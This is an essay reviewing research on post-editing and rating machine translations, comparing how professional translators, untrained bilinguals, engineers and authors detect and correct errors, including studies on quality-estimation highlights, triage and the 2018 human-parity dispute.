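*StalePO* (2026) measures how closely post-edits follow their drafts in 24,220 segments translated from English into Hindi. The editors had corrected the output of an older neural system. In 55.3% of cases, their final version was closer to that output than to a newer language model's translation, which they had not seen. This was 2.3 times as common as the reverse. But post-editors are supposed to keep whatever is usable, so this result doesn't by itself show that they relied too much on the draft. In the French experiment, the students kept much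 of their drafts' vocabulary. After post-editing, the texts based on the idiomatic draft still had more varied vocabulary, but the differences in sentence structure were no longer significant.

How much reviewers correct may also depend on where they think a text came from. In Zouhar and colleagues' study, professionals first post-edited machine translations, then reviewed a set of translations that included raw machine output. The researchers expected the reviewers to change the raw output much more than the post-edited texts, but the reviewers did not. Tamchyna told Slator's *Machine Translation Quality and Post Editing Speed Research* that he suspected the reviewers had expected the translations to be correct. The raw output may also have been nearly as good as the post-edited versions.

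Professional post-editors do not defer to every cue they are shown. In *Hindsight Quality Prediction Experiments in Multi-Candidate Human-Post-Edited Machine Translation* (2026), they chose one of several machine drafts to work on and could see an automatic quality score for each, but they frequently ignored the scores and started from a language model's draft. This is evidence about how they choose a draft, and they might still overlook the errors in the one they choose.

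*Smarter edits?* (van Tellingen, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct recent measurement of what professionals miss in language-model output. Eight experienced translators post-edited English-to-Dutch translations of news and biomedical texts. The drafts came from xTower, a fairly small language model, and the researchers had planted two critical errors in each text, such as a changed negation, a serious mistranslation or an omission. Without assistance, the translators corrected 20 of 32 planted errors (62.5%). They had no time limit, so the ability to produce a good translation does not guarantee that someone will notice a serious error in a fluent one. The experiment did not include translation from scratch, so it can't show how much the draft contributed to the missed errors.

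### Highlighting possible errors for professionals

If fluent errors are hard to find because they don't attract attention, software could highlight them for the checker. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 42 professionals working from English into Italian or Dutch. Six of them post-edited the texts beforehand to help create one set of highlights, 24 did the main task, and 12 assessed the results. The texts were social media posts and biomedical abstracts, first translated by NLLB, a neural system.

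The 24 post-editors worked under four conditions, with three people per condition in each language:

- no highlights;
- highlights on passages that at least two of three earlier professionals had changed;
- highlights from xCOMET, a quality-estimation model trained on errors that people had marked;
- highlights on words about which the translation system itself was uncertain.

No kind of highlight made people consistently faster. Speed depended more on the individual and the type of text. Two thirds of those who had highlights were slower with them on biomedical texts, some taking twice as long, but the same proportion were faster on social media posts. Italian post-editors with highlights changed more than twice as much text as those without, while Dutch post-editors with highlights changed about a third less.

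Post-editing improved the drafts under all four conditions, and overall quality scores differed little between them. Error counts varied more:

| | None | Earlier professionals | xCOMET | System's uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major errors left in Italian (55 in the draft) | 19 | 6 | 28 | 42 |
| Major errors left in Dutch (39 in the draft) | 24 | 32 | 30 | 18 |
| Planted critical errors corrected, both languages | 44% | 63% | 60% | 60% |

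The Italian results suggest that very good highlights help and poor ones do harm, but the Dutch results don't follow that pattern. With three people per cell, one careless or unusually thorough translator could account for much of the difference.

The results for the 13 planted errors favour highlights more clearly, but there are exceptions. In one biomedical sentence, the researchers removed a negation, so "no significant differences" became "significant differences". Half of the post-editors without highlights corrected it. Both automatic methods highlighted the error in both languages, yet only a third of the post-editors with uncertainty highlights and half of those with xCOMET highlights corrected it. In another sentence, none of the post-editors without highlights corrected a wrong acronym, while 58% of those with the earlier professionals' highlights did, although it wasn't highlighted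 for them in either language. A highlight elsewhere in the sentence may have made them look, or they may have been more careful.

Van Tellingen and colleagues found a larger improvement. Translators corrected 62.5% of planted errors without highlights and about 90% with them, though speed and overall quality didn't improve. This is a best case, because xCOMET had marked only 11 of the 16 planted errors and the researchers added the missing highlights by hand. If translators corrected 90% of the highlighted errors and 62.5% of the others, xCOMET's own highlights would have brought the total to about 82%. The total would be lower if the highlights made translators less careful with unmarked passages.

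Most translators in both studies thought the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. Some of Sarti and colleagues' participants found the highlights distracting. Translators' opinions are therefore a poor guide to whether a warning works, perhaps because they cannot know about the errors they overlook.

### Sending only low-scoring segments to a person

Companies also use quality estimation to decide which segments a person should check, a practice that Sarti and colleagues describe as widespread in the translation industry. Software scores each segment, a person post-edits those below a chosen threshold, and the rest get little or no checking. This saves people from reading many good sentences, but an error in a high-scoring segment may go unnoticed.

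How many errors go unread depends on how well the software recognises fluent errors. In Sarti and colleagues' study, xCOMET highlighted 62% of the planted errors. Highlighting words is a different task from scoring whole segments, but the figure can illustrate the problem. Suppose that a large job contains 100 serious errors and that the software sends 62 of them to a post-editor, who corrects 60% of those. The finished text would contain about 63 serious errors. Of these, 38 would be in segments that no person had checked, so a better post-editor could not have corrected them.

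The uncertainty method highlighted all 13 planted errors, so software can sometimes detect fluent errors. But it also marked 16% to 20% of the text, and a company that sent every marked segment to a person might save very little work.

Triage may also work less well for the newest systems. In *Hindsight Quality Prediction Experiments*, the rank correlation between one quality-estimation score and a score based on reference translations was lower for language models (0.43) than for neural systems (0.49). The same experiments suggest that quality-estimation scores are better at finding errors in mediocre translations than at separating very good translations from slightly worse ones. A company could measure what it misses by having a translator check a random sample of the high-scoring segments against the source. But the translator would be looking for rare errors in fluent text and would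 probably miss some too.

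## Professional translators and untrained bilinguals as post-editors

In an experiment by van Tellingen and colleagues, experienced translators overlooked more than a third of the serious errors planted in their drafts. No untrained bilinguals worked on the same drafts, so the experiment can't show whether they would have overlooked more. To find out what training adds to translators' checking, researchers have to compare translators with people who know both languages but have never learned to translate.

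### Post-edited texts and translations from scratch

Lesznyák reviews the research and finds little support for the common expectation that post-edited machine translations are worse than translations from scratch. Most of the studies she cites found no difference in quality. Fiederer and O'Brien found in 2009 that post-edited texts scored slightly higher for clarity and accuracy, while translations from scratch scored higher for style. Since neural systems became widely available, more studies have found post-editing to produce better translations. Lee and Choi, for example, asked seven professionals to translate a statute from Korean into English, their second language, and to post-edit DeepL's translation of a statute. The post-edited texts were better than both the translations from scratch and DeepL's raw output.

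Lesznyák warns that the samples in this research are small, so real differences can easily fail to reach statistical significance. A study of ten people that finds no significant difference is weak evidence that the two methods are equally good.

Daems's doctoral thesis, *A translation robot for each translator?* (2016), studied students and professionals translating general texts from English into Dutch. Daems also found comparable overall quality. Post-edited texts conveyed the meaning of the source somewhat better, while translations from scratch were better as Dutch. Fiederer and O'Brien found much the same trade-off.

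These comparisons are weaker evidence about checking than they may seem, because the quality of a post-edited text comes partly from the machine. Lesznyák found that trainees at the start of their course made an average of 7.87 accuracy errors when post-editing, while those who translated from scratch made 11.44. So beginners can produce a more accurate text by correcting a draft than by writing their own. But a trainee who changed nothing would submit the machine's draft, which might already be better than anything the trainee could write. To measure checking, researchers have to compare the final text with the draft, as Lee and Choi did.

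### Trainees and untrained bilinguals in both tasks

Wu's (2022) master's thesis at Macquarie University, *Differences in the process and products of translation and post-editing between bilinguals*, comes closest to testing the strict claim that a checker must be able to produce the work. Wu compared advanced trainee translators with untrained bilinguals, all working with English and Chinese. Both groups translated and post-edited while thinking aloud, and Wu recorded their voices and screens. Raters judged the finished texts.

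The trainees' average rating was higher for every text in both tasks, although not every trainee did better than the bilinguals. Wu found some differences in how the two groups translated, but no significant differences in how they post-edited.

Even if both groups went through the same steps, such as rereading the source sentence and trying another phrase, the trainees' texts may have been better because the trainees made better decisions at each step. Thinking aloud may also have made the groups more alike by helping the bilinguals notice problems, as it seems to have helped Robert and Brunette's revisers.

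The higher averages suggest that translation training, or something that goes with it, helps people post-edit. The overlap between individuals is harder to interpret because the strict claim is about the ability to translate, which some people develop without taking a course. A bilingual who post-edits as well as a trainee is a counterexample only if they translate clearly worse than the trainee. Wu's trainees did not all outperform the bilinguals in translation either, so some of the untrained participants may have been quite good translators.

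Trainees' higher averages in both tasks don't show whether the gap between them and bilinguals is smaller in post-editing than in translation. Even a smaller gap, which one might expect if checking takes less skill than producing, would not show that it does. Suppose a trainee makes 8 errors when translating a text from scratch, and a bilingual makes 24. Both then correct a machine draft of a similar text with 20 errors. The trainee corrects three quarters of them and leaves 5, while the bilingual corrects half and leaves 10. The gap has shrunk from 16 errors to 5, mainly because both people started from the same draft, but the trainee is still much the better checker.

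*The Role of Professional Experience in Post-editing* describes an earlier study of eight translators, in which those with less experience made more errors in passages they translated from scratch than in passages they post-edited. The machine's draft therefore seemed to reduce the difference in quality between more and less experienced translators' work, though their ability to check a translation may still have differed.

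### Lay users at a university

Aranberri, Labaka and colleagues (2014), in *Comparison of post-editing productivity between professional translators and lay users*, recruited six professional translators and six computer scientists at the University of the Basque Country. The computer scientists had little experience of translation, although some university staff there have to prepare the same material in two languages. Each participant translated one text from English into Basque and post-edited a statistical system's output for the other. One text contained computer science course descriptions, and the other contained popular science articles. The table gives average speeds in words per hour, with the computer scientists' speeds for each text calculated from their individual results.

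| | Translating | Post-editing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals, course descriptions | 372 | 477 | +28% |
| Professionals, science articles | 330 | 350 | +6% |
| Computer scientists, course descriptions | 382 | 553 | +45% |
| Computer scientists, science articles | 391 | 315 | −19% |

Aranberri and colleagues conclude that lay users seem to benefit more from machine translation, but they did so only on the course descriptions, which were in the computer scientists' own field. Over both texts, the computer scientists gained 12% and the professionals 18%. Each figure in the table is an average of only three people. One computer scientist translated the science articles at 567 words per hour, almost twice as fast as the other two. Without that person, the computer scientists' 19% loss on those articles becomes a gain of about 4%.

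Speed is also a poor measure of skill. The computer scientists were faster than the professionals even when translating from scratch (386 words per hour against 351), but this does not show that they were better translators, because Aranberri and colleagues did not assess the quality of the final texts.

Aranberri and colleagues measured how much of the machine's wording survived, using BLEU points to compare the draft with the post-edited texts. On the course descriptions, the overlap was 40 for the computer scientists and 23 for the professionals. On the science articles, it was 29 and 27. They suggest that the computer scientists could easily recognise usable passages and terms in their own field. The small difference on the science articles fits this, since computer scientists who accepted whatever they saw would probably have kept much more of that draft than the professionals did. One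 computer scientist who post-edited the science articles said she couldn't tell whether the machine's terms were right, so she looked them up anyway. But the study did not assess quality, so we cannot know how many of the passages the computer scientists kept contained errors.

### Bilingual health workers

Many health departments in the United States lack the resources to translate their leaflets for people who speak little English. Turner, Bergman and colleagues (2014), in *A Comparison of Human and Machine Translation of Health Promotion Materials*, tested whether post-editing by health workers could meet this need. Bilingual health professionals corrected machine translations from English into Spanish, and two bilingual public health professionals compared the results with human translations without knowing which was which. They preferred the human translation for a third of the documents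 and the post-edited one for another third, and considered the rest equally good. According to *Addressing language disparities*, a slide presentation of the study, a human translation took 17 hours to six days and cost $130 to $1,200, while post-editing took three minutes to an hour and cost less than $30.

The same approach worked badly for Chinese. In *Machine Translation of Public Health Materials From English to Chinese* (Turner, 2015), five native Chinese speakers with backgrounds in health post-edited output from Google Translate's statistical system. One had no translation experience and another had ten years. Raters preferred the human translation for all 20 documents compared, because the post-edited versions had awkward word order, inconsistent terms and sentences that had lost their meaning.

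The Chinese drafts were probably worse. Post-editors gave them an average of 3.3 out of 5 for preserving the meaning and 3.1 for fluency, compared with 4.2 and 3.7 for the Spanish drafts, although the documents were different. Bilingual health workers may therefore look competent only when the draft is good. Current systems translate into Chinese much better than Google did in 2015, so repeating the Chinese study might give results more like those of the Spanish study. But preferences are a lenient test of a fluent translation, because a rater can prefer a text without noticing an error in it.

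Turner then replaced the post-editor with an experienced public health translator, who corrected four documents under the original instructions to change only what was necessary and not rewrite. Five native speakers of Chinese compared her versions with the human translations. Three preferred the human translation every time, and the other two judged both versions of one document equally good, so her expertise made little visible difference.

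Changing the instructions seemed to help more. Three of the original post-editors, including the one with no translation experience, corrected ten more documents and could now take as much time and effort as a high-quality translation needed. All three slowed down, two of them to about a third of their earlier speed. A rater preferred the human translation for six documents and considered the post-edited version equally good for the other four.

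These follow-ups are too small to show that translation skill doesn't matter. The second used different documents and a single rater. The human translations also had an advantage, because health departments usually review theirs several times, while the post-edited versions had only one round of review. The instruction not to rewrite may also have prevented the experienced translator from using her skill. She and others thought many sentences would have been easier to retranslate from the English.

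The post-editors also differed in how good they thought the drafts were. The experienced translator gave her drafts an average of 1.75 out of 5 for preserving the meaning, while the post-editor with no translation experience gave an average of 3.9. They worked on different sets of documents, and translators may be stricter. But someone who believes a draft is nearly right has less reason to search it for errors, so this difference could affect how people check drafts even when they know both languages equally well.

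### Experience among people who already translate

In studies that compare students or novices with experienced translators, both groups have usually learned to translate. A small difference between them therefore doesn't show that an untrained bilingual would do as well.

In Daems's thesis, the students' texts were comparable in overall quality to the professionals', and whether a text was post-edited or translated from scratch usually mattered more than which group produced it. But the professionals made fewer errors of meaning, and omissions were more noticeable in the students' work in both tasks. The students looked at the target text more often when post-editing, while the professionals' eye movements were much the same in both tasks. Daems recommends teaching students how to spot and solve problems of meaning.

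Stasimioti and Sosoni (2021), in *Investigating post-editing*, found a larger difference. In 2018, ten translators with more than five years' experience and ten with no more than three post-edited Google's neural machine translations of two short educational texts from English into Greek. Participants had no time limit, but they also had no dictionaries or internet access. They were told to correct the texts fully without making stylistic changes. A professional translator classified their edits word by word. The table gives averages per text.

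| | Experienced | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 7.2 | 8.8 |
| Keystrokes | 453 | 318 |
| Necessary edits made correctly | 26 | 17 |
| Necessary edits made incorrectly | 3 | 5 |
| Necessary edits not made | 11 | 17 |
| Edits that only reflected a preference | 8 | 4 |

On these figures, the experienced translators made about 64% of the necessary edits correctly and the novices about 42%. The difference comes mostly from detection. The experienced translators attempted about 72% of the necessary edits and got about 89% of those right, while the novices attempted about 54% and got about 78% right. In the Antwerp study, by contrast, better translators corrected more of DeepL's errors without clearly detecting more of them. The comparison is imperfect, because a novice may have noticed a problem in the Greek and chosen not to edit it.

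The experienced translators also made about twice as many changes that merely reflected their preferences. Stasimioti and Sosoni recommend training experienced translators to avoid overcorrecting and novices to avoid undercorrecting.

Stasimioti and Sosoni's significance tests seem to treat each person's two texts as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. A more basic problem is that nine of the ten experienced translators had worked as post-editors, and none of the novices had. The experienced group may have checked better because they had practised checking, rather than because they were better at translating.

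The earlier studies that Stasimioti and Sosoni review had mixed results. Schaeffer and colleagues found that students corrected significantly fewer errors than professionals and took longer when revising human translations between English and German. Nitzke compared twelve professionals with twelve students and found no significant difference in time or keystrokes, but these don't measure how many errors a person corrects.

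### What else differs between translators and bilinguals

Translators often know their languages better than the people researchers compare them with. Of Aranberri and colleagues' six computer scientists, three reported an upper-intermediate level of English and three an advanced one. Someone at the upper-intermediate level may miss an error because they misunderstood the English sentence. In *What the Harm?* (2024), a study of gender bias in machine translation, students and professional translators had to correct the gender of words referring to people in Google Translate's output from English into Italian. The students made fewer edits. In one sentence, the professionals also replaced an awkward rendering of "overseeing", but the students left it. The researchers think the students mostly looked at the Italian, probably because their English was weaker. The students may also have understood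 the task as correcting only gender.

The two groups also differed in motivation. In the study by Aranberri and colleagues, the professionals handled the texts like ordinary jobs, while the university staff were volunteers. A person whose income depends on clients has a reason to be thorough even in an experiment. But professionals may also dislike post-editing. Three of the six said that the machine's draft had badly hindered them, although two of those three worked 35% and 50% faster with it. Four of the six computer scientists thought it had helped. An irritated translator might rewrite good passages or skim bad ones, and neither would be good evidence of how well they can check a translation.

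In Turner's second follow-up, three post-editors produced better-rated work when they could take longer, though their skills had not changed. If the translators in a study take an hour and the bilinguals take 20 minutes, a difference in quality may reflect how long each group thought the job deserved. Giving everyone the same amount of time avoids this problem but favours people who already work quickly, often the professionals.

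The people who judge the results are often translators. A professional translator classified all the edits in Stasimioti and Sosoni's study, and one of Turner's two original raters was a public health translator and certified medical interpreter. Translators can recognise errors that other readers would miss, but they may also prefer phrasing they were trained to use. Lay readers might not share these preferences, so translators' ratings could exaggerate the gap between translators and untrained bilinguals. Counting how many planted errors post-editors catch reduces this problem.

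Labels for participants can also be misleading. The "translators" in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* include linguists, students and professors. *Post-editing of Technical Terms based on Bilingual Example Sentences* (Chan, Lee and colleagues, 2023) calls its participants bilingual non-experts, but they were 61 master's students in translation. They were non-experts in the technical fields of the patents they worked on, so the experiment tests checking without subject knowledge.

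### How a study could isolate translation skill

A better study would recruit bilinguals with a wide range of translation ability and measure that ability with a translation test, whatever their qualifications. It would separately test their knowledge of each language, for instance by asking them to explain difficult source sentences. The most informative participants would understand both languages very well but translate poorly. Comparing their post-editing with that of good translators who have similar language knowledge would show whether knowing both languages is enough.

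All participants would correct the same drafts for the same pay, perhaps with a bonus for accuracy. The researchers would record each person's experience with post-editing and the subject matter, and compare people with similar experience. In one task, participants would only mark errors, and in another they would also correct them. This would separate detection from repair more clearly than inferring detection from people's edits.

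The researchers would also have to count the correct passages that each person made worse. In an experiment by Chan and colleagues, students saw technical terms that Google Translate and Baidu had translated from English into Chinese, along with example sentences from other patents, and gave the best translation of each term. They corrected 67% of the wrong translations but replaced 16% of the correct ones with wrong ones. Half of the translations were wrong by design, so accuracy rose from 50% to 75%. At the same rates, the students would have made the terminology worse in any draft where fewer than about one term in five was wrong. The experiment probably overstates the danger in ordinary post-editing, because it drew attention to particular terms and gave little context. Still, Chan and colleagues mention an earlier study in which patents post-edited by novice translators scored lower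 than the raw output of Google and Baidu.

Such a study would need far more people than most of the studies above. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups, researchers need about 64 people in each. Testing whether the gap between the groups is larger in translation than in post-editing could take even more, because it means estimating the difference between two gaps.

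Even a large study of this kind would leave some doubt, because people who become good translators may have been unusually careful readers all along. To address this, researchers could randomly assign untrained bilinguals to a translation course or to the same number of hours of advanced language teaching, then give both groups the same drafts to check. If the translation course improved their ability to find errors as well as fix them, relying on untrained bilinguals to find errors would let more errors through.

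## Subject experts as post-editors: knowledge of the field against skill in translation

Some people with no training in translation understand the subject of a text better than most translators do. Temizöz (2013), in *Postediting Machine Translation Output and Its Revision*, collected examples of wrong terms from a Turkish engineer. Translators sometimes render "heat capacity" as *sıcaklık kapasitesi*, which means "temperature capacity", or translate "brake lining" word for word as *fren astarı* when mechanics say *fren balatası*. The wrong terms are made up of ordinary Turkish words, so a reader from outside the field has no reason to question them.

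Subject experts can also spot an implausible number. In the garbled statistic about unpaid bills that the Antwerp students had to correct, an economist with no Dutch would doubt the figure of 7.9 households in ten, but would probably believe the misplaced 0.62 unless they checked the Dutch text or knew the statistics. Similarly, an engineer would question an instruction to remove an airbag with the battery still connected, but would have less reason to question a sensible procedure that differed from the one in the source.

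### Ten engineers and ten translators

Temizöz gave ten professional translators and ten engineers from car factories in Turkey the same draft to edit. Google Translate had translated the 482-word text, about dismantling scrap cars, from English into Turkish a few years before Google adopted neural translation. Participants could see the English and use the internet. None had worked as a post-editor. The translators had no background in engineering and the engineers had no training in translation, although nine of the ten engineers had to translate at least occasionally at work.

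Temizöz scored the texts herself, using a reference translation by a translator and an engineer working together. A minor error cost one point and a major error five. The scores work out as:

quality = 100% × (1 − error points / 482)

A text with 55 error points therefore scored 88.6%. The pass mark was 75%.

Google had mistranslated several recurring terms, so Temizöz scored everything twice, once counting every repeat of an error and once counting only its first occurrence. She also repeated the analysis without the two lowest scorers in each group. The p-value in the table is the probability of a gap at least this large arising by chance if the groups were equally good. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

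| | Translators | Engineers | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats counted, everyone included | 61.3% | 75.6% | 0.064 |
| Repeats counted, lowest scorers removed | 65.6% | 81.5% | 0.034 |
| Each error counted once, everyone included | 89.3% | 90.7% | 0.47 |
| Each error counted once, lowest scorers removed | 91.2% | 91.8% | 0.73 |

The engineers' advantage was significant only when Temizöz counted repeated errors and removed the lowest scorers, two translators and two engineers. She justified the removals with questionnaire answers, which showed that the translators had only three to five years' experience and no translation degree, and that the engineers had equally short careers, had not translated technical texts and had studied metallurgy. But she chose these criteria after seeing the scores, and the people she removed did not differ much from those she kept. For example, she kept an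 electrical engineer who also had a short career and no practice in translating, and whose score was less than one percentage point above that of one of the metallurgists. Removing the four widened the gap only from 14 points to 16, and the p-value fell mainly because the remaining scores varied less.

After the same removals, the difference in minor language errors also became significant, with translators leaving an average of 7.8 and engineers 15.9.

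### Why repeated terms decide the result

When workers scrap a car, they deliberately set off its small explosive devices, such as those that tighten the seat belts. In the English text, this is called "deployment". Google translated the word as *dağıtım* ("scattering") instead of *patlatma* ("explosion"). According to Temizöz, this word caused most of the repeated errors.

By her count, 12 of the 20 participants left between 24 and 35 major terminology errors, and the other eight left five or fewer. When repeats of the same wrong term are excluded, nobody had more than five. Thirty major errors take 31 percentage points off a score, so whether participants passed depended largely on whether they had corrected one or two terms.

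Eight of those twelve people were translators and four were engineers. The difference is suggestive, but Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.17. Terminology accounted for about 147 of the average translator's 187 error points and 76 of the average engineer's 118. All other errors added about 40 points for the translators and 42 for the engineers.

Temizöz had expected the translators to understand the English better, but both groups left an average of 2.3 major mistranslations. The text included the phrase "the pyrotechnic device multiplug", meaning the plug on the device. Google omitted the plug, and some translators turned the remaining words into "multi-pin pyrotechnic device", which doesn't exist. Temizöz attributes this error to misreading the English rather than ignorance of engineering. The distinction seems doubtful here, because someone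 who had unplugged such a device would find the English much easier to read.

Whether to count repeated errors separately depends on what the score is for. A mechanic using the translation meets the wrong word in one instruction after another, which is a reason to count every occurrence. But if the score is meant to measure what the checker knows, thirty repeats of a wrong word reflect one gap in knowledge, and a colleague who knows the right word can correct them all with one search and replace. The industry has no settled rule. Temizöz cites O'Brien's comparison of eleven evaluation schemes, only three of which gave instructions about repeated errors.

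The translators tried to make up for what they didn't know by looking things up, which took them an average of 10.8 minutes, four times as long as the engineers. One translator looked up "deployment" in an online dictionary three times within four minutes and still left 26 major terminology errors, 23 of them repeats. A dictionary lists several possible words, but choosing between them requires some idea of what the mechanic is doing. The lowest-scoring translator and the lowest-scoring engineer both said they had post-edited parts of the text without understanding them well.

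### Practice with technical texts

The participants' experience of translating technical texts predicted their scores better than their profession did. These are average scores with repeats counted, and the number of people in brackets:

| Translates technical texts | Translators | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Regularly | 86.0% (2) | 88.3% (6) |
| From time to time | 62.9% (2) | 68.5% (1) |
| No | 52.5% (6) | 52.4% (3) |

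Everyone who regularly translated technical texts passed, and everyone else failed. Translators and engineers with similar practice scored about the same. One translator with three degrees in translation and at least nine years' experience, but no practice with technical texts, scored 56%. Counting each error only once reduces the gap between people with regular practice and those with none from about 35 percentage points to 6.

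Temizöz concludes that expertise and experience in the subject are the main factors in post-editing quality. Her table suggests a narrower conclusion, because three engineers with degrees in their field did no better than translators from outside it. The engineers who passed also translated technical texts as part of their jobs, but they all had at least nine years' experience as engineers, more than any of the engineers who failed. Their results could therefore reflect practice in translating, a longer career in engineering, or both. The participants also reported their own translation practice, and Temizöz grouped them after she knew their scores.

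Temizöz reviews two older reports that differ on whether technical experts are safe post-editors. In Van Slype's 1979 report to the European Commission, bilingual engineers and other users took eight minutes to post-edit 100 words, while translators and revisers took 22. Both groups' texts were rated 98% intelligible, though an intelligible text can still be wrong. Vasconcellos and Léon, who worked with machine translation at the Pan American Health Organization, warned in 1985 that even technical experts may misread a draft and introduce a wrong meaning as they correct it. They would use experts as post-editors only for texts needed for information.

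### When each group revised the other's work

Within about a month, Temizöz paired each engineer with a translator and asked them to revise each other's post-edited texts.

| | Before revision | After revision | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers revising translators, repeats counted | 61.3% | 81.1% | 19.8 |
| Translators revising engineers, repeats counted | 75.6% | 79.7% | 4.1 |
| Engineers revising translators, each error once | 89.3% | 93.6% | 4.3 |
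| Translators revising engineers, each error once | 90.7% | 93.8% | 3.0 |

The engineers' larger gain was significant when repeated errors were counted each time (p = 0.006) but not when each error was counted once (p = 0.12). The translators' drafts also contained more errors to remove. With each error counted once, the engineers removed 38% of the error points in the translators' drafts and the translators removed 31% of those in the engineers' drafts, which is not a large difference.

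Which engineer received which translator's draft explains much of the rest. Four engineers who had handled the repeated terms well in their own post-edits each received a draft in which the translator had handled them poorly. They reduced the major terminology errors from about 30 per text to five or fewer, and these four texts account for almost three quarters of the engineers' total gain. Of the four engineers who had left many of these errors in their own texts, one removed most of them from the translator's draft and the other three removed none.

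No translator had the same opportunity. The two translators who had handled the terms well happened to be paired with engineers who had also done so, and the four engineers' drafts with many wrong terms all went to translators who had made similar errors. With different pairings, the translators' gain could have been much larger.

The other four translators had left many terminology errors in their own texts. The drafts they received from the engineers had few, and the translators didn't put the errors back. They may have recognised the right terms, which they hadn't found themselves. If so, recognising a term takes less knowledge than supplying it. But they may also have left the engineers' wording alone because nothing about it looked wrong.

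Temizöz concludes that the reviser's knowledge of the subject matters more than the post-editor's. The final scores don't support this, because the texts ended up about equally good whichever group did the post-editing.

It would be cheaper to have an engineer check a list of terms before anyone starts. SimulTrans, a translation company whose website Temizöz quotes, describes a similar procedure in which subject experts help to review a glossary, then check the terminology of the finished translation, and a linguist reads the text last. Temizöz cautions that companies may be describing an ideal. But most of her translators' error points came from terminology, so a reliable glossary could have prevented most of them. The translators could have compiled the list of doubtful words themselves, since they knew which ones they kept looking up.

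A current language model might well choose the right word for "deployment" from the context, which would remove most of the engineers' advantage on this text. In a field with newer or rarer terms, a model could still choose a wrong term. If it used that term consistently in fluent sentences, a translator would have even less reason to question it.

### Authors who correct their own papers

A researcher who post-edits a translation of their own paper already knows what the source text means. In *Machine Translation as an Academic Writing Aid for Medical Practitioners*, Parra Escartín, O'Brien and colleagues (2017) studied five doctors in this position, all native speakers of Spanish who needed to publish in English. Each wrote a paper in Spanish and then post-edited an English machine translation of it. A professional proofreader helped the researchers assess the quality.

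These doctors' strengths and weaknesses differ from those of Temizöz's engineers, who were correcting Turkish, their own language. A doctor who understands the English will immediately notice a sentence saying that a drug "reduced" a symptom it had worsened. They are less likely to notice an unidiomatic phrase, or a sentence that means something slightly different to a native speaker. A proofreader can improve the phrase, but may not realise that the sentence has the wrong meaning if it makes sense, so author and proofreader could both read the paper carefully and miss the same error. The experiment had only five participants, used a system from 2017 and had no translators post-editing the same papers, so it can't show whether authors check better than translators would.

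In *Translate your Own*, a larger study using neural translation, Bawden, Peng and colleagues collected post-edits of about 350 abstracts of natural language processing papers, translated from English into French. The post-editors were either academics in the field, whom the researchers encouraged to correct their own abstracts, or trainee and professional translators. This allows a direct comparison, but academics correcting their own abstracts know both the field and what they meant. Separating these two advantages would require academics to correct other people's abstracts as well.

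Subject expertise may be less useful when the readers are not experts. *Pilot study on medical translations in lay language* compares doctors with translators as post-editors of medical guidelines for the general public, translated from Dutch into French. A doctor is well placed to notice a wrong dose, but might leave in a technical term that few patients would understand. Writing for patients is a separate skill, which people with medical or translation degrees may lack.

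### Which skill the checker needs

In the strict claim, "the work" a checker must be able to produce can mean a translation or a text in the field. Temizöz's results don't fit either meaning on its own. Most of her professional translators failed, so general translation skill was not enough, and an engineering degree was not enough either. Those who passed were the ones who regularly translated technical texts.

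This is compatible with the strict claim if "the work" means translations of that kind. The engineers who passed are not counterexamples, because they translated at work and nobody tested how well they did it. However, they had learned to translate without training, so a rule requiring checkers to hold a translation qualification would have excluded six of the eight people who passed and admitted several who failed.

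Even this narrower version of the claim depends on how Temizöz counted errors. When repeated errors were counted once, all 20 participants passed, including those who had never translated a technical text. But in instructions for mechanics, most of them left a wrong word for setting off explosives, which they could have corrected by asking an engineer one question.

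## Judging translations without correcting them: professionals and lay raters

A rater reads a translation, usually beside the source text, and either scores it or marks its errors without correcting them. A rater who notices "the PS cup" but can't think of the right French has still completed the task. The Antwerp students had to correct errors as well as find them, and they failed to repair about half of those they had detected in DeepL's draft. Rating therefore tests the ability to check a translation separately from the ability to correct it, although a rater may still have to imagine a better version to decide whether this one is good enough.

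### Scales, rankings and marked errors

Much of the evidence about raters comes from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, where research groups enter their systems in a competition and people judge the output. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) describes how the judging has changed. In 2006, raters gave each translation a mark out of five for adequacy (how much of the meaning it conveys) and another for fluency. But *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?* (Fischer and Läubli, 2020) reports that raters struggled to tell a translation that kept "most" of the meaning from one that kept "much" of it. From 2008 to 2016, raters ranked several translations of the same sentence, which is easier but doesn't show how far apart the translations are. In 2017, WMT switched to scores on a continuous scale, mainly for adequacy.

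Unlike a single score, an MQM score shows what the rater noticed, because it adds up errors the rater marked and labelled by type and severity. In Freitag and colleagues' version, a major error adds 5 points and a minor one adds 1, except that minor punctuation errors add 0.1. A segment too garbled to analyse gets 25, and matters of taste add nothing. Lower scores are better. The researchers tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it separated the systems well and gave a stable ranking, so the weight doesn't measure how much harm an error does.

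Suppose that a machine had translated the help-page sentence about the traveler ticket as *Si lo deseas cambia el color del logotipo de la entrada del viajero*. A careful rater would mark *color* as a major accuracy error, because the English says "size", the informal "you" as a minor error, because the client wanted the formal one, and the missing comma after *deseas* as minor punctuation:

5 + 1 + 0.1 = 6.1

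A rater who didn't compare the Spanish closely with the English would miss *color* and give the segment 1.1. If two raters catch the error and a third misses it, the average is (6.1 + 6.1 + 1.1) / 3, or about 4.4. The translation gets a better score because one rater overlooked an error, so these scores depend on the raters as well as the translation.

### The 2018 dispute over human parity

In 2018, Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft claimed that their neural system translated news from Chinese into English as well as professional translators did. According to Fischer and Läubli, bilingual crowd workers (people recruited online for small paid tasks) rated many separate sentences for adequacy, and the scores for human and machine translations did not differ significantly.

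Two groups repeated the evaluation that year. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk had raters compare whole articles, and the raters scored the human translations significantly higher. This shows that a checker's verdict depends on what they can see. Someone who sees sentences in random order can't notice, for example, that a translation calls the same product by two different names. Toral, Castilho and colleagues kept the sentences separate but recruited professional translators, who also rated the human translations significantly higher. Their result bears more directly on whether checking requires the skill to produce a translation, because it suggests that professionals noticed differences that crowd workers had missed.

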